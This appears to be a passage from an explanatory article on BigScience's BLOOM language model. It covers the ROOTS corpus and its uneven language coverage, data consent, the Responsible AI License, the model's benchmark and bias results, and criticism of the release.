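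The catalogue grew to 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. Participants also proposed 456 websites, whose text BigScience took from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. These hand-picked sources and computer code together made up 62% of ROOTS.

The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection that also draws on Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues say they used it because earlier large models had relied heavily on web text, and leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. They add that the hand-picked sources fell about a third short of the amount of text that would make the best use of the computing time.

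Native speakers still had some control over this part, because they set the filters for each of the 13 OSCAR languages BigScience used. One filter relied on words such as "the" and "of", which are frequent in ordinary prose and rare on pages stuffed with search keywords. Speakers checked the list of these words for their language and set the minimum a page needed to be kept. The filters removed 5% of the Basque documents and 49% of the Bengali ones. Speakers had to keep insults and any word for a race or sexual orientation off the list used to filter pornographic spam. An earlier project's block list had removed text by LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English along with the pornography.

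The deadline also affected ROOTS. BigScience developed a tool for removing personal information in more than 100 languages, but ran out of time to test its effects and used simpler pattern matching on the OSCAR text instead. A bug restricted the code collected from GitHub to programs under one family of licenses.

### Forty-six languages, very unequally

ROOTS covers 46 natural languages, counting Chinese twice because it has two scripts, and 13 programming languages. The amounts differ enormously:

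| Part of ROOTS | Gigabytes | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 30.0% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261 | 16.2% |
| French | 208 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175 | 10.9% |
| Programming languages | 175 | 10.8% |
| Basque | 2.4 | 0.15% |
| All 21 Niger-Congo languages | 0.4 | 0.03% |

Nearly half of the 46 languages in BLOOM's training data belong to the Niger-Congo family, but together they make up only about 0.027% of the text. More than half of that is Swahili. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, about the length of a novella. So although the number 46 fairly reflects whom BigScience tried to include, it is a poor guide to what BLOOM could learn.

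The comparison with Basque suggests that volunteers alone could not close the gap. Basque has more than five times as much text in ROOTS as all the Niger-Congo languages combined, and its volunteers could use a large existing web collection. Masakhane's members had much less digital text to find. Laurençon and colleagues concede that relying on medium and large digital sources favors privileged voices and varieties of language. Even so, English made up 30% of ROOTS, which was a low share for the time.

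### Permission, consent and the law

BigScience also wanted the people who own texts, or appear in them, to have a say in how those texts are used. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed a permanent international body for this purpose. Owners would keep control of their texts through standard agreements that specified how host institutions could use them. Participants with ties to Africa and Southeast Asia had pressed for a fair share of the benefits because they feared that outsiders would exploit fully open data. Their concern was in tension with the openness BigScience had promised in its grant application.

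The body did not exist by the time training began, so BigScience instead asked some owners directly for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde* and the Allen Institute for AI, which manages a large collection of scientific papers. The project kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so that each could have its own terms. After considering licenses, privacy risks and agreements with owners, BigScience could redistribute 223 of the 498 components, or 45%. Researchers who needed the rest could apply to join the project's continuing analysis of the corpus.

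This was more careful than scraping the web and publishing nothing, but it fell well short of getting authors' consent. Laurençon and colleagues admit that it is nearly impossible to identify the individual authors in a web crawl and ask them. That applies to all of OSCAR and to some of the hand-picked sources, such as WuDao, a Chinese web collection.

The legal work led to a playbook for language researchers on the rules that different countries apply to data about people. It was useful because American researchers can often rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but other countries may not recognize fair use, and it may not cover research in companies.

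### How BLOOM's license works

Training took about three and a half months and 1.08 million GPU hours. It used 384 of the 416 processors, and the other 32 were kept as spares because one or two failed in a typical week. The electricity for the run caused an estimated 25 tons of carbon emissions, compared with 70 for OPT, a model of similar size from Meta. BLOOM used a third more electricity than OPT, but it ran on France's largely nuclear supply, which is much cleaner. Adding the manufacture of the equipment and the energy it used while idle brings BLOOM's total to 81 tons.

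BigScience released the trained parameters, or weights, with a model card covering BLOOM's intended uses and likely failures. Participants from several working groups wrote the card together, mostly in live discussion. Their list of uses to avoid helped determine what the license would forbid.

The organizers first considered a license for non-commercial use only, but decided to restrict particular uses instead. In the last of their June 2022 articles for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jernite and colleagues explain that they could not clearly define commercial use, and that whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than its other features. For example, a hospital's paid service may be harmless, while a free disinformation campaign is not.

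The idea came from *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), in which Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued that developers could use licenses to make ethical guidelines legally enforceable. Contractor also took part in BigScience and co-wrote the article on BLOOM's release. *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes the material on to impose at least the same restrictions.

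BLOOM's license, which BigScience (2022) dated 19 May, meets both. It lets anyone copy, change, share or sell the model without paying a fee, and BigScience claims no rights in the text a user generates. In return, users must obey 13 restrictions and require their own users to do the same. The restrictions also apply to models derived from BLOOM, including a smaller model trained on its outputs. The source code has a separate, ordinary open-source license.

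Enforcement looks like the license's weak point. The license is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", but BigScience never became a legal entity. It is unclear which of the more than a thousand participants would sue a violator, or who would pay for the lawsuit.

### How well BLOOM performed

Later models are far better than BLOOM, but its test results show how close a volunteer-based project came to the standard of 2022. The most useful outside comparison is HELM, a set of English-only tests that Liang and colleagues ran on many models that year. According to Le Scao and colleagues, BLOOM was about as accurate on them as the original GPT-3, and less accurate than OPT and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was among the best on fairness, average on bias and slightly worse than average on toxic language. This was a respectable result for a model with less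 than a third of its training text in English, though it put BLOOM a generation behind the best English models on release.

BLOOM generally translated better between languages with more text in ROOTS. The evaluators used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. Given one example, BLOOM scored 45 from English into French and 37 from Swahili into English, but only 2.6 from English into Yoruba. Between Swahili and Yoruba it scored about 1, which is too low to be useful. Le Scao and colleagues attribute this to the two languages having fewer than 50,000 tokens each in the training data. That figure must be a mistake, because their table lists 236 megabytes of Swahili, which would come to millions of tokens. Their broader explanation, that the languages were underrepresented, is still plausible.

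BLOOM often beat M2M-100, a model built for translation. But most of these comparisons used a version of M2M-100 with 615 million parameters, which made BLOOM nearly 300 times larger. On a standard programming test, BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems on the first try. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth of BLOOM's size, solved 15.4%.

BigScience also trained a version of BLOOM, called BLOOMZ, to follow instructions, using a collection of tasks in 46 languages. BLOOM had scored close to random guessing on several multilingual tests of reasoning and sentence completion. BLOOMZ did much better on the same tests, which were not among its training tasks. BLOOMZ was probably more useful than BLOOM for people who wanted a model to carry out requests.

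### The bias test

The evaluation group tested BLOOM for social bias in English and French with 1,677 pairs of sentences. Each pair had a stereotyped statement and a version about a different group, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". The group prompted the model to choose which was more likely or realistic. A model that always chose the stereotype would score 100%, and one with no preference 50%.

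BLOOM scored 49.8% overall in English and 50.6% in French. Religion had the highest score in both languages, at 53.8% and 53.0%. Le Scao and colleagues write that the result "suggests an overall absence of bias", but they warn that other researchers had found faults in the original sentence pairs, only some of which the new version corrected. They add that the test's designers had checked it on models that fill in missing words, which work differently from BLOOM, and that it covered two of BLOOM's 46 languages.

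A model that did not understand the question and chose at random would also score 50%. BLOOM may have done this, since it performed near chance on several other prompted tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence that BLOOM was unbiased. Jernite and colleagues had written before the release that such tests can reveal bad cases or help compare similar models, but cannot guarantee that a bias is absent.

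### Objections to the release

Critics objected to the license from two sides. Some thought it too strict to count as open. The technology company noze notes on its page about *BLOOM* that the restrictions keep the license from being strictly open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not approve licenses that rule out particular uses.

*BigScience Open RAIL-M License* reports that people often asked whether BLOOM was open and whether they could share modified versions. It answers yes to both and concludes that the name "RAIL" had failed to make this clear. This is correct about access but does not address the objection about restricted uses. The simplest solution is to call BLOOM open-access, as BigScience usually did, and keep "open source" for its code.

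A more specific complaint appeared in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion page that Jernite opened under the name yjernite. One clause of the license forbids spreading generated text in any context without disclosing that a machine wrote it. A researcher posting as murawaki, who studies ways to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, objected that disclosure would defeat the purpose of the technique, which might one day help people evade censorship. The researcher warned that the clause could threaten the whole field if other licenses adopted it. A BigScience member thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the point with colleagues, but no decision appears on the page.

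Conversely, one can object that releasing the weights is unsafe under any license, because someone who means to do harm can download BLOOM and ignore the terms. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it has no practical way to do so on someone else's computer.

The organizers respond, as they had already argued against GPT-3, that outsiders need access to a model to find its faults. In the overview that Ilić co-wrote, Jernite and colleagues say that the people a model affects are best placed to decide how to study and use it. This argument is fairly convincing for BLOOM, which was no more capable than models that companies already offered to the public, so a malicious user gained little from it. The argument would be weaker for a much more capable model, because a single misuse could do more damage than outside research prevents.

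### What came after

The license may have spread further than the model. In August 2022, BigScience (2022) adapted it for any machine-learning model, under the name Open RAIL-M. A modified version covered Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, according to *Notes on BLOOM, RAIL and openness of AI*, and Meta released OPT under similar terms. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined more than 170,000 model repositories and found that such licenses were becoming more common. It also found many different versions and called for standard clauses to avoid confusing users.

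BigScience's influence on later models is harder to establish. According to the noze page, the project directly influenced OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model, but OLMo's own developers would be a better source. BigScience's filtering code and its software for writing prompts are public, so other groups can reuse them without adopting its way of working.

It is also unclear whether the use restrictions have prevented any harm. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) again found growing adoption of such restrictions but argued that developers still needed tools to find out whether users were obeying them.
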